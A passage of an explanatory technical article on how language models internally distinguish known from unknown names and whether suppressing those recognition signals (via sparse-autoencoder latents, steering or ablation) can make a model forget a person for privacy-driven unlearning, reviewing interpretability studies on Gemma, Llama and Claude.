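# Suppressing entity-recognition features so that a language model treats a known person as unknown

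## What is entity recognition in a language model, and why suppress it to forget a person?

Entity recognition is the process inside a language model that separates names of people, films, cities, songs and other entities it can recall facts about from names it cannot. The difference is clearest in chat models, which are language models trained further to answer users' questions. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how its chat model, Claude, answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines for lack of information when asked the same about Michael Batkin, a name it doesn't know. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar refusal when Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, was asked about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who does not exist.

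Not every model behaves this way. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) measures how well models recognise names. Some of the models it tested often decline to answer when asked about little-known names, while the others always give a confident biography, right or wrong.

Suppressing entity recognition means changing the internal signal for one famous name, such as Michael Jordan, so that the model treats it like an unknown name, such as Michael Batkin. Judging whether that amounts to forgetting requires distinguishing recognition, stored facts and the decision to answer. Recognition is the internal signal that a name is familiar. Stored facts are details about the person, such as a birthplace, team or spouse, that the model can produce from its weights, the numbers fixed in training. The decision to answer is whether the model gives a substantive reply or declines for lack of knowledge.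 Ferrando and colleagues call declining for this reason *knowledge refusal*, to distinguish it from refusing a harmful request.

A model can recognise a name without knowing any facts about the person. When Ferrando and colleagues increased the recognition signal for Wilson Brown, an invented person, the model stopped declining to answer and gave a fluent, made-up answer (a hallucination). Anthropic's researchers did much the same with Batkin, and Claude replied that he plays chess. Both edits changed recognition, and the model then answered even though it had no facts to give. Anthropic also describes the same error happening without an edit, when Claude recognises a name, knows nothing else about the person, and makes something up.

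A language model's weights contain facts about a famous person such as Jordan. Researchers suppress the features that recognize him in the hope that the model will then decline to answer questions about him. This edit isn't designed to delete any facts, so the main question is whether it affects them at all.

### How a model recalls a fact

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The name of the sprinter Pietro Mennea may become four tokens: Piet, ro, Men, nea. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately. Many researchers think of the MLP as a memory that responds to a pattern by adding associated information.

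Both parts add their output to the vector that is already there. If x is the vector at one position, a the output of the attention heads and m that of the MLP, then layer ℓ computes

x(ℓ) = x(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ).

This running sum is called the residual stream. What one layer adds to it stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so "nea" is the first position where the model can combine the whole of Mennea's name. Researchers usually read and change recognition signals at this last token, called the name token.

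The standard account of factual recall comes from Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They studied two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, on about 1,200 prompts each. The models completed all of these prompts correctly, so the results cover only known names.

Early layers gather facts at the name token. Geva and colleagues translated the vector at that position into the words that scored highest for it. For the quarterback Joe Montana in GPT-J, these included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback", although nothing in the prompt had yet indicated which fact was wanted. In the upper layers, close to half of the top 50 words also appeared in Wikipedia text about the subject. Switching off the early MLP layers at the name token reduced that share by about 88 percent, while switching off attention there reduced it by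 less than 30 percent.

Later attention heads move the relevant fact to the end of the prompt. In what Geva and colleagues count as a separate step, the last position has already received the relation, which is the kind of fact requested about the person. They found that blocking the last position from attending to the name in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60 percent. For 68.2 percent of GPT-2's prompts, the final answer was the top word in the output of at least one attention layer at the last position. Ferrando and colleagues found a similar arrangement in Gemma 2. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, one head promoted "Clippers" and "Raptors", two of his teams, and another promoted "NBA" and "basketball".

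The last layers turn the result into words. The model converts the final vector at the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then starts its answer with a likely token.

Newer work supports this order of events. In *Relation Before Entity*, Agarwal (2026) took pairs of prompts that differed only in the item they asked about, such as France and Japan, and copied internal vectors from one to the other in four models. In early and middle layers, a swap at the name token made the model give the other item's answer in 90 to 100 percent of cases, while a swap at the last position did so in about 2 percent. In late layers the pattern reversed. Agarwal tested countries, verbs and chemical elements, not people, but the result still implies that a suppression edit at the name token has to act before the information moves to the last position. *Tracing How Language Models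 Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) studied facts that depend on a date and also found that attention heads reading the last name token were causally important. It also found a parallel route by which the last position reads the date directly.

The location of the facts is much less settled. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, confirmed the role of early MLP layers in GPT and Llama models, but found that early attention contributed more in models built on Qwen. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, called the picture of facts stored in particular MLP layers simplistic and misleading. They searched for the smallest set of layers that a name has to pass through before the model can give a certain fact. For about 80 percent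 of facts in Llama 3.1 8B, and slightly more in Qwen3 8B, they found a second set of layers that could do the same job. They could not tell whether the models normally use these backup routes, but a method that blocks one route may still leave the fact retrievable.

The same experiments suggest that editing the recognition signal may come too late to stop the model from gathering facts about a person. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, the model needed to process the name token only through layer 5, on average, to answer correctly. Ferrando and colleagues found the best recognition signals for that model in its middle layers. If both measurements hold for a given person, the facts are already at the name token when the edit takes effect. Some may also have moved to later positions, which in about half of Llama's cases needed to read from the name token at one of the layers before the edit.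 Editing the signal could still stop the model from using the facts it has gathered.

### Latents, directions and edits

The numbers in a residual-stream vector mean little one by one. Researchers therefore look for directions: fixed combinations of those numbers that go with some property of the text. One tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small network trained on a model's internal vectors. It rewrites a vector x as

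x ≈ Σ aⱼ dⱼ + b.

Each dⱼ is the direction of one entry, called a latent, in a large learned dictionary. The latent's activation, aⱼ, measures how strongly it fires on this input, and b is a constant vector. The SAE is trained to reconstruct x accurately while using few latents at once, so most activations are zero on any given token. Ideally, each latent that fires represents something a person can name. Ferrando and colleagues found latents that fire mostly on known names and others that fire mostly on unknown ones. A simpler method, which needs no SAE, subtracts the average vector for unknown names from the average for known names to get a known–unknown direction.

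Real residual streams have thousands of dimensions, but a two-dimensional example shows how a direction can be used. Let the vector at the name token be x = (3, 4), and let d = (1, 0) be the direction for "known name". The projection of x onto d measures how far x points in that direction, and it equals the dot product d·x = 3. Suppose later layers read a fact, such as "plays basketball", along a direction f = (0.6, 0.8), which is partly aligned with d. Before any edit, that reading is f·x = 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.

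| Edit at the name token | Formula | New vector | Reading of the fact along f |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | x | (3, 4) | 5 |
| Steering with α = −10 | x + αd | (−7, 4) | −1 |
| Ablation of the component along d | x − (d·x)d | (0, 4) | 3.2 |
| Setting the projection to q = 1 | x + (q − d·x)d | (1, 4) | 3.8 |

Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the model's activations as it runs, and ablation removes the activations' component along that direction. A third edit sets the projection onto the direction to a chosen value. It is the gentlest of the three if ordinary inputs also produce that value. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) call the span of such values the natural range.

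None of the edits changes the second coordinate. If the fact lay entirely along that axis, at right angles to d, the edits would leave it unchanged, and the model would lose only the sign that the name is familiar. Because f leans towards d, the reading weakens, and under strong steering it turns negative. The edits therefore damage the fact's readout without changing the weights that supplied the fact. The steering strength in the example is realistic. Ferrando and colleagues steered with multiples of their steering direction about twice as long as the residual-stream vector. The vector (3, 4) has length 5, so the equivalent here is about 10.

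Ablating a latent differs slightly from ablating a direction. If the SAE gives the known-entity latent an activation of 2, setting that activation to zero subtracts 2d and leaves (1, 4). The remaining 1 comes from other latents and the constant b, which may also point partly along d.

Ablation can also be applied to the model's weights. Ferrando and colleagues altered every matrix that writes to the residual stream so that none could write along the unknown-entity direction. This edit applies to every name the model processes. Forgetting one person requires a narrower edit, such as one that uses a direction separating that person from other people. In *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*, Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) look for such a direction, which they call a signature. They split the vector into a part along the signature and a part at right angles to it,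 and shrink only the part along it.

### Why use recognition to remove a person

Developers may have to remove a person from a model for privacy reasons, including legal duties to erase personal data. Retraining the model without any text about the person is the sure way to do this, but it is far too expensive to repeat for each request. Researchers have therefore developed cheaper methods, called unlearning. Entity-level unlearning aims to remove everything the model has learned about a person or thing. *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* (2026) uses Jackie Chan as an example. The model should stop reproducing any information about him, however a user phrases the question.

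Forgetting "any information" about a person is difficult because somebody has to specify what that covers. According to *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025), most methods collect a list of texts about the person and train the model not to reproduce them. *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) notes that the outcome depends heavily on the quality of that list, and that most methods assume someone has already supplied it. The list will have gaps if the person is a film star with thousands of recorded facts, and compiling one for a private person means gathering the data that the person wants gone.

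If questions about Chan's birthplace, films and family all draw on the same name token, suppressing recognition at that token might cover every fact without anyone having to list them. *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Yamashita, Ito and colleagues, 2025) builds a method on this idea, using Stephen King as an example. It defines forgetting as a state in which the model's internal response to the target resembles its response to an unknown entity. Training requires the person's name and general sets of known and unknown names, but no facts about the person. The training objective also has a natural stopping point. Methods that only lower the probability of certain answers have none, and can badly damage the model's ability to write.

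Suppressing recognition at a person's name does not cover every question about them. A question about the player who won six titles with the Chicago Bulls while wearing number 23 contains no name token for Michael Jordan, so the suppression has nothing to act on. Mahmood and colleagues note more generally that aliases, relations and contextual clues can all lead a model back to a person whose name it no longer recognizes.

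Any claim that a model has forgotten someone should be checked against four questions. The first is how the model responds to direct and indirect questions about the person, including whether it declines to answer or invents details. The second is what information about the person can still be read from the model's internal vectors. The third is who else the change affects, such as people with similar names, colleagues, or users asking about something unrelated. The fourth is who can reverse the change.

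A method can pass one of these tests and fail another. Mahmood and colleagues tested an earlier unlearning method, ReGLU, on real entities known to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Afterwards, the target's name appeared in only 1.5 percent of answers, but words associated with the target had about 13 times their original probability in the first ten steps of an answer, a sign that the target was still active inside the model. Perplexity on harmless text, which measures how badly a model predicts what comes next, rose by 51 percent, so the model would also have been worse for people with no connection to the target.

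How easily the suppression can be reversed depends first on whether it is applied while the model runs or written into the weights. Steering lasts only while the operator keeps the extra code running, and anyone with a copy of the original weights can leave that code out. Yamashita and colleagues change the weights instead. Someone who receives only the altered model cannot turn the change off, and would have to recover the facts by clever questioning, reading the internal vectors or further training.

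## How are the signals for known and unknown names found?

To find these signals, researchers question a model about thousands of names, sort the names into known and unknown by how well it answers, and search its internal states for differences between the two groups. The procedure from Ferrando and colleagues matters most for suppression, because Che and Li build on it, as do Yamashita and colleagues.

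### Sorting the names and scoring the latents

Ferrando and colleagues took real names from Wikidata, a public database of facts, along with several attributes for each name.

| Type | Names | Attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Basketball players | 7,487 | Birthplace, birth date, teams |
| Films | 10,895 | Director, screenwriter, release date, genre, duration, cast |
| Cities | 7,904 | Country, population, elevation, coordinates |
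| Songs | 8,448 | Artist, album, publication year, genre |

The researchers turned the attributes into unfinished sentences, such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by", and had the base version of Gemma 2 (the model before any chat training) complete them. A program compared each completion with Wikidata's entry, allowing for small differences in spelling. A name counted as known if the model got at least two attributes right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They excluded names with exactly one right answer. The unknown names all belong to real people, films, cities and songs. They used half of the names to search for latents, 10 percent for validation and 40 percent for testing.

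The next step was to run the model on these prompts and record the residual stream at the name token in every layer. SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection that covers every layer of Gemma 2, turned each recorded vector into latent activations. For each latent, Ferrando and colleagues then counted how often it fired, meaning how often its activation was above zero:

f(known) = known names on which the latent fires ÷ all known names

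f(unknown) = unknown names on which the latent fires ÷ all unknown names

s(known) = f(known) − f(unknown)

The last quantity is the separation score. It equals 1 for a latent that fires on every known name and no unknown one, and 0 for a latent that fires equally often on both. Swapping the two terms gives s(unknown), the score for unknown-entity latents. Both scores depend only on how often a latent fires, not on how strongly.

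A high score on players alone could come from a latent for famous athletes. To find something more general, the researchers computed the score separately for each of the four types and judged every latent by its lowest result:

known-entity latent = the latent with the highest value of min over types of s(known)

They searched all layers at once and chose the unknown-entity latent in the same way, using s(unknown). They also excluded any latent that fired on more than 2 percent of random tokens from the Pile, a large text collection, so that the selected latents would respond specifically to names.

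This table uses invented numbers to show which latents the rule scores highly. Each cell is the percentage of known names on which a latent fires minus the percentage of unknown names on which it fires.

| Latent | Players | Films | Cities | Songs | Average | Lowest | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 − 10 = 70 | 75 − 15 = 60 | 65 − 20 = 45 | 70 − 15 = 55 | 57.5 | 45 | 0.6% |
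| B | 97 − 2 = 95 | 90 − 10 = 80 | 45 − 35 = 10 | 70 − 15 = 55 | 60 | 10 | 0.4% |
| C | 90 − 20 = 70 | 85 − 20 = 65 | 80 − 20 = 60 | 85 − 20 = 65 | 65 | 60 | 5% |

The rule selects latent A. Latent C has the highest minimum score but is excluded because it fires on too many random tokens. Latent B is nearly perfect on players and has a higher average score than A, but it barely separates known cities from unknown ones.

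### What the selected latents respond to

In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, separation scores rise until about layer 9 and then level off. The lowest score across types follows the same course, so the early layers hold weaker and more specialised latents, while the general ones appear from the middle layers on. Che and Li identify the two winners as latent 7957 in layer 13, for known names, and latent 11898 in layer 15, for unknown names. On 800 names that had played no part in the search, they measured AUROCs of 0.874 and 0.745. (AUROC is the chance that a signal ranks a random pair of names, one from each group, the right way round. Guessing gives 0.5.)

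The known-entity latent fires on "Michael Jordan", "San Francisco", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine". The unknown-entity latent fires on invented variations of famous names, such as "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". One extra letter was enough for Jordan, although a human reader would still guess who was meant. Ferrando and colleagues also recorded both latents on sentences about companies, apps, monuments and scientists, which were not part of the search, and took the results as a sign that the latents are highly general.

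A harder check used 283 real songs released after the models' training data ended. The models should not know these songs, and nothing about the titles marks them as fake. The researchers repeated the whole search on Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, then ran this check on three models.

| Share of new songs on which the latent fires | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known-entity latent | 6% | 22% | 13.4% |
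| Unknown-entity latent | 53% | 55% | 76% |

The difference is in the expected direction in every model. Some of the errors may come from the titles, since a new song can share its title with an old one. Even so, in Gemma 2 2B the unknown-entity latent did not activate on nearly half of the new songs. A name can evidently be unknown to a model without activating this latent, so one latent can't be the whole difference between known and unknown names. An edit that changes only this latent for Michael Jordan would reproduce only part of what makes a name unfamiliar.

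The other two models also showed the same layer pattern. Che and Li cite a further repetition, by Vicentino, on a Qwen model.

Ferrando and colleagues concluded that the latents can't be explained by how predictable a name is. They tested this because a token like "Jordan" after "Michael" is easier to guess than the last piece of an obscure surname. On ordinary web text, they compared each latent's activation with the probability that the model had given to the token. The correlations were tiny, at most 0.067 in any of the three models.

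That conclusion is probably right, but the test is weaker than it looks. The known-entity latent in Gemma 2 2B fires on only 0.6 percent of tokens, so it can hardly correlate strongly with anything. Even if those tokens were a full standard deviation more predictable than the rest, the correlation would be only about 0.08. The same researchers did find that tokens that activated the unknown-entity latents tended to be less predictable than average. A comparison restricted to names would be more conclusive.

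### Errors in the labels

The search depends on the known and unknown labels, and Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that some are wrong. A model can correctly guess an attribute of something it knows nothing about, or know a lot about a person and still fail the particular questions in the dataset.

The two-answer threshold keeps many lucky guesses out of the known group. Suppose a model has no information about a song but has a 40 percent chance of guessing its genre, a 10 percent chance of guessing its year, and no chance of guessing the artist or album. If the guesses are independent, the song has a 4 percent chance (0.4 × 0.1) of being classed as known, a 42 percent chance of being dropped from the dataset, and a 54 percent chance of being correctly classed as unknown. With a threshold of one right answer, 46 percent of such songs would enter the known group.

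Facts that the questions don't cover are harder to account for. Three of the four attributes for cities are numerical, so a model that can describe a town's history, industry and famous residents may get only the country right, and the town is left out. A player whom the model knows mainly as a coach could fail on birthplace, birth date and teams, and be placed in the unknown group. This matters for forgetting because a developer who makes Jordan's internal state resemble that of the unknown names may be matching it to names the model still knows something about.

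Random labeling errors mostly shrink the scores. If a tenth of the labels in each group are wrong, a latent that tracks real knowledge perfectly will fire on 90 percent of the "known" names and 10 percent of the "unknown" ones, and score 0.8 instead of 1. Systematic errors can do more harm. For example, if a model guesses a city's country from the spelling of its name, the search may favor latents that respond to spelling.

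Other researchers have tried to make the labels more reliable. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), a study of Polish language models, sampled five answers about each athlete and had another model grade them. The stricter of its two grading schemes counted an athlete as fully correct only if all five answers passed. This makes a single lucky answer matter less, but the scheme also failed answers cut short by a length limit, so it can understate what a model knows. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* gives no credit for a confident biography that contains nothing true of the person in question. Counting refusals instead would not work, because some of the models in that study never refuse.

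In *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, Gottesman and Geva (2024) labeled each entity with the share of questions a model answered correctly, instead of sorting entities into two groups. They used 3,472 real entities, with an average of 5.3 questions per entity and several wordings of each question. Pythia 12B, an older open model, scored 0.67 on George Washington. The two-answer rule would label him as known, the same as someone about whom the model answered every question correctly.

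### Probes and averages

Gottesman and Geva did not need an SAE to read familiarity from the name token. They trained a probe, which is a small formula that predicts a label from a model's internal vectors:

predicted share of correct answers = σ(θ · z)

Here z is the average of the vectors at the name token in three layers about three-quarters of the way through the model, after rescaling. Training adjusts the weights θ, and σ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. Across six models, the probe's predictions for entities outside the training set had a correlation of 0.58 to 0.68 with the models' actual accuracy. The number of visits to an entity's Wikipedia page had a correlation of only 0.25 to 0.32 with accuracy, so the probe was detecting more than fame. When the researchers trained Llama 2 further on Wikipedia articles about certain entities, the scores for those entities rose, while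 the scores for other entities tended to fall.

The same kind of formula can sort names into two groups, in which case its output is the probability that a name is known. The known–unknown direction needs no training at all, only two averages:

v = mean of x over known names − mean of x over unknown names

If known names average (3, 4) in a two-dimensional model and unknown names average (−1, 4), then v is (4, 0). Rescaling v to length 1 gives (1, 0), the "known name" direction in the earlier example of steering and ablation. A new name at (2.5, 6) has a projection of 2.5 onto this direction, which is nearer to the known average of 3 than to the unknown average of −1. Che and Li computed such known–unknown directions at layer 15 of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, using separate sets of names to build and test them.

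The method also works in a newer model, Gemma-4-12B. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) built a direction by contrasting well-known athletes with obscure or invented ones. It sorted athletes not used to build it, including half-familiar ones, with an AUROC of 0.80. Brzezinka read the vectors at the end of the question, where the model has already combined the name with the words around it, so a direction from that position may not work for an edit at the name token.

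The meaning of a direction depends on the names used to find it. Brzezinka also trained probes to tell real Polish names from invented ones, and they reached AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.93 in the largest model of each of four families. A classifier given only the letters of the names reached 0.79, so much of the task could be done from spelling alone, even though Brzezinka had matched the invented names to the real ones in token length. In the models with extra training on Polish, the probe's score also rose with the popularity of a real person or place. It hardly rose in the other models, where the signal may mainly have marked whether a name was real.

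Several different directions can separate known names from unknown ones. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, compared real names with invented ones such as "Norlandia" in Gemma 2 2B, and all six of their detectors could tell the two apart. They built one direction from average internal states and another from the output weights of cautious and confident opening words. Both separated the names almost perfectly, yet they were nearly at right angles to each other (cosine 0.11). This can happen if, for example, every known name sits near (3, 3) and every unknown one near (0, 0). Either coordinate alone is then enough to sort them, and erasing the first leaves the second intact. So even when a direction separates the names well, editing along it may not remove the signal.

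SAEs are not better detectors than these simpler tools. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared the two on 113 classification tasks, including identifying which athletes play basketball. Adding SAE-based probes to a set of ordinary ones slightly lowered the average result when training data were plentiful. The SAE probes also brought no overall gain when the researchers corrupted up to half of the training labels, so using an SAE does not make up for unreliable known and unknown labels. Simple baselines outperformed SAEs on *AxBench* (2025) too, a benchmark for concept detection and steering.

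*Position* (2025), a paper on the proper uses of SAEs, stresses that an SAE learns concepts without anyone specifying them in advance. This is an advantage over a probe or a difference of averages, which a researcher computes from two chosen groups of names and which will therefore absorb any other difference between the groups, such as spelling or fame. Gemma Scope's SAEs had no labels for known and unknown names, yet they already contained latents that separated the two. Ferrando and colleagues used their labels only to pick out those latents. A researcher can also look up what else activates a latent. Because a latent is inactive on most tokens, the researcher can set its activation at a given name to zero. A projection has some value on every token, so the researcher must decide which value counts as neutral.

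### A signal for "known", not for one person

The selection rule guarantees that the chosen latents work across entity types, because it ranks each latent by its lowest score on players, films, cities and songs. An SAE latent that fired only on Michael Jordan would score 0.001 on a set of 1,000 known players and 0 on films, cities and songs. Its lowest score would be 0, so it would not be selected. A latent that fired only on famous basketball players would fail for the same reason.

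Averaging has much the same effect. In a known–unknown direction built from 1,000 known names, Jordan's vector contributes a thousandth of the known average, so almost nothing specific to him remains. Yamashita and colleagues aim to remove single entities, but they also start from general latents. They use the same kind of score to compare known entities such as Harry Potter with invented names such as "Jaime Vasquez". For their unknown group, Ferrando and colleagues used real names that the model had failed on. A known person made to resemble the unknown group could therefore look nonexistent under Yamashita's method but real and obscure under Ferrando's.

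Switching off the known-entity latent wherever it fires would therefore affect how the model treats Jordan and every other name that activates it, including LeBron James and San Francisco.

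## How does recognising a name affect whether the model answers?

A recognition signal is useful for forgetting only if changing it changes how the model answers. Researchers have proposed two ways it could. The signal may affect the decision to answer, with the model declining by default unless it recognises the name. It may also affect recall, by changing how much information later layers read from the name. Both could happen in the same model, but the evidence comes from different models, and much of it concerns names those models did not know.

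### Declining as the default

The Jordan and Batkin examples come from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024. The researchers trained a dictionary of 30 million features to stand in for the model's MLP layers. These features are like SAE latents, but they reproduce the MLPs' outputs rather than the residual stream. The researchers traced which features raised or lowered which others on a given prompt, then checked the resulting diagram by changing those features in the real model.

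Haiku declines to discuss Batkin only when it is answering as an assistant. Given the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without conversation formatting, the model continued with "Pickleball".

When a user asked which sport Batkin plays, features related to sports pushed the model to name one, but a group of "can't answer" features pushed harder towards an apology. Their main input came from features that fire on almost any chat prompt, which is why Lindsey and colleagues describe declining as the default. A group of "unknown name" features added to this input. These also seem to be on by default, since the tokens of Batkin's name and a general feature for first names were enough to activate them.

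Jordan's name instead activates features specific to him, which activate a group of "known answer" and "known entity" features. That group inhibits the "can't answer" features, and the Jordan features also inhibit them directly. The Jordan features might therefore still inhibit the refusal if a developer suppressed only the "known answer" and "known entity" features.

The researchers then turned each group of features up or down on both prompts. In the table, the multiples give the strength of the change, and the percentages are probabilities for the start of the model's reply.

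| Features changed | Michael Batkin (unknown name) | Michael Jordan (known name) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Refusal 99.7% | Basketball 99.9% |
| "Can't answer" | Turned down (−10×): chess 39%, tennis 11.5% | Turned up (+20×): refusal 54%, basketball 34% |
| "Known answer" | Turned up (+5×): chess 51%, refusal 9% | Turned down (−20×): 91% for an opening that led to words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
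| "Unknown name" | Turned down (−20×): chess 88% | Turned up (+20×): basketball 99% |

All three changes to the Batkin prompt produced an invented sport, and Anthropic describes the chess answer as quite consistent. The results for Jordan are more relevant to forgetting, but they are more mixed. The model refused only when the researchers directly turned up the "can't answer" features, and even then "basketball" kept a third of the probability. Turning down the "known answer" features, the edit closest to suppressing recognition, replaced "basketball" with odd, uncertain-sounding words. Turning up the "unknown name" features had almost no effect, and the researchers could not get a refusal that way before the model broke down.

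Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that the changes had to be very large compared with the features' activations on the original prompts, which they take as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism. They also say that their tracing method gives satisfying results on about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published cases are successes. The Jordan results therefore show that recognition can influence the answer in one model, on one question, but not how often suppressing it would produce a refusal.

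### A familiar name without the facts

The same mechanism can fail without any edit. When a user asked Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it offered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. When asked for a paper by Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, the model said it could not confidently name one.

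Several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features from the Jordan prompt were also active for Karpathy, though more weakly, and suppressed the "can't answer" features. None of the "known answer" features were active for Batson. When the researchers strengthened them, the model invented a paper for him, and stronger changes had a larger effect. When they weakened the same features for Karpathy, the "can't answer" features became more active and the model eventually refused to answer.

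Here, suppressing the model's recognition of a real person's name led to a refusal, but the model had no correct answer to give anyway. It did have one for Jordan, and the same kind of edit produced no clear refusal. Two prompts are too few to explain the difference, but the person-specific features may be much stronger for Jordan and so continue to counteract the refusal after the general signal is gone.

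Ferrando and colleagues found a signal that may track whether a model knows the answer to a particular question, rather than whether it recognizes the name. They compared the internal states of Gemma 2B, an earlier chat model, just before it gave correct and incorrect answers, excluding refusals. One latent separated the correct answers from the errors with an AUROC of 0.73 on questions about films, cities and songs that mixed known and unknown names. In ordinary text, that latent fires on phrases about undisclosed or unknown information. They read it at the end of the prompt, so an edit at the name token would affect it only indirectly.

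A model may also lean towards declining a question that it could answer. In one example on the Transformer Circuits Thread, a site for interpretability research, Claude played a preschool child. The role raised the activation of "I don't know" features, although the model could answer the question by default. Similarly, a refusal to answer a question about Jordan would be weak evidence that the model had lost the facts about him.

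### Less attention to the name

The second mechanism concerns the attention heads that carry facts from the name token to the end of the prompt. A head at the last position scores each earlier token and then converts the scores into weights that sum to 1. The weight on the name determines how much of the information there the head copies. Leaving out some rescaling, the score is

score = q · Kx / √n,

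where x is the residual stream at the name token, K is a fixed matrix that turns it into a "key", q is the "query" from the last position, and n is the length of the key. Steering replaces x with x + αd, which changes the score by α(q · Kd)/√n. If that term is negative, the head pays less attention to the name.

A small change in a name's attention score can greatly change how much a head copies from it. Suppose the name has a score of 2 and the only other token has a score of 0. The name then gets a weight of e²/(e² + 1), or 0.88. If steering lowers its score to −1, the weight falls to 0.27, so the head copies less than a third as much from the name, even if the fact is still fully present there.

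Ferrando and colleagues looked for this effect in Gemma 2 2B. They concentrated on head 5 in layer 18 (L18H5) and head 3 in layer 20 (L20H3), which extract facts for all four entity types in the study. Both heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Steering the name token with the unknown-entity latent reduced that attention even when the name was known. Steering with the known-entity latent increased attention to unknown names.

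Any large change to the residual stream might disturb attention, so the researchers compared each entity latent with ten random SAE latents from the same layer, applied at the same strength. They used 100 prompts and averaged the change in attention over all later heads. The table shows how many of the ten comparisons had a statistically significant difference in the expected direction.

| Model | Known-entity latent raises attention (unknown names) | Unknown-entity latent lowers attention (known names) |
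|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The right-hand column is relevant to suppression because it shows the effect of making a known name look unknown. Its results support the mechanism in two models but mostly not in Gemma 2 9B, where the top unknown-entity latent did hardly better than random latents. The second-ranked latent in that model passed nine of the ten comparisons. So the latent that best detects unknown names is not always the best one to steer with, and a developer would have to test several.

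These comparisons show that the effect is larger than a random latent's, which is a weak test. Ferrando and colleagues also measured attention and refusals in separate experiments. They did not test whether restoring attention to the name would make the model answer again, so the drop in attention may cause the refusals or only accompany them.

### How often steering produces a refusal

For the refusal experiment, the researchers turned their unfinished sentences into questions and asked them of the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. They detected refusals by searching the replies for common phrases, such as a statement that the model has no access to real-time information, so they would have missed refusals in unusual wording.

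All the questions were about names the model did not know. The researchers counted refusals per 100 questions separately for players, films, cities and songs. They steered with α between 400 and 550, about twice the length of the residual-stream vector, whereas the attention comparisons in the Gemma models used an α of 100. These results don't show whether values in the latents' natural range have any effect on refusals.

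Without steering, the model refused some of the questions in every category. Adding the unknown-entity latent raised refusals to nearly 100 percent in all four categories, while adding the known-entity latent lowered them slightly. Removing the unknown-entity direction from the model's weights lowered them the most. The control runs steered with ten random latents at the same layers and strengths. Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B showed similar but weaker patterns, except that the known-entity latent did not reduce refusals in Llama.

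These rates were measured on names the model did not know. Refusing is already a natural response for a chat model asked about an obscure player, so steering only has to make it more common. For Michael Jordan, the same edit would have to overcome a correct answer that the model gives with near certainty. The near-total refusal rate therefore doesn't show how often steering would make the model refuse to answer about a famous person.

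There is less evidence on known names. Ferrando and colleagues give an example in which steering made Gemma 2 2B refuse a question about a well-known basketball player, and another for the 9B model. An appendix adds a test on 100 questions about known names, but only for Llama 3.1 8B, which they included because it already refused so many questions about unknown names. They report that the unknown-entity latent increased refusals but do not give a rate. This test is the study's most direct evidence that suppression could make a model decline to discuss people it knows, but it used only one steering strength.

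The researchers steered both the name token and the tokens after the question that mark the end of the user's turn. The model begins its answer right after those final tokens, so steering them may have caused some of the refusals by directly affecting the decision whether to answer. Steering only the name token could have a weaker effect.

Adding the unknown-entity latent made Gemma refuse a question about a famous player, but turning up the "unknown name" features left Claude's answer about Jordan unchanged. This difference has several possible explanations, because the two studies used different models, dictionaries and positions. The Gemma edit acted at the end of the prompt as well as at the name, and Claude's Jordan-specific features may have blocked the refusal. A developer therefore can't assume that a signal which marks unknown names in one model will make another model decline to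 answer.

### Asking the model whether it knows the name

The experiments so far test recognition indirectly, through questions about a person's birthplace or sport. Ferrando and colleagues also put the question directly, with the prompt "Are you sure you know the player…?" and a request to answer yes or no. They measured the difference between the model's logits for "Yes" and "No". (A logit is the raw score that the model converts into a probability, and a difference of 2 makes "Yes" about seven times as likely as "No".)

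Steering known names with the unknown-entity latent made the model less inclined to say that it knew them. Steering unknown names with the known-entity latent made it slightly more inclined to say so. Gemma 2 9B behaved similarly. But Gemma 2 2B leaned towards "Yes" for unknown names even without steering, so its answers are a poor guide to what it knows. A developer who suppressed recognition of Jordan would therefore learn little by asking this model whether it knew him.

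### What chat training adds

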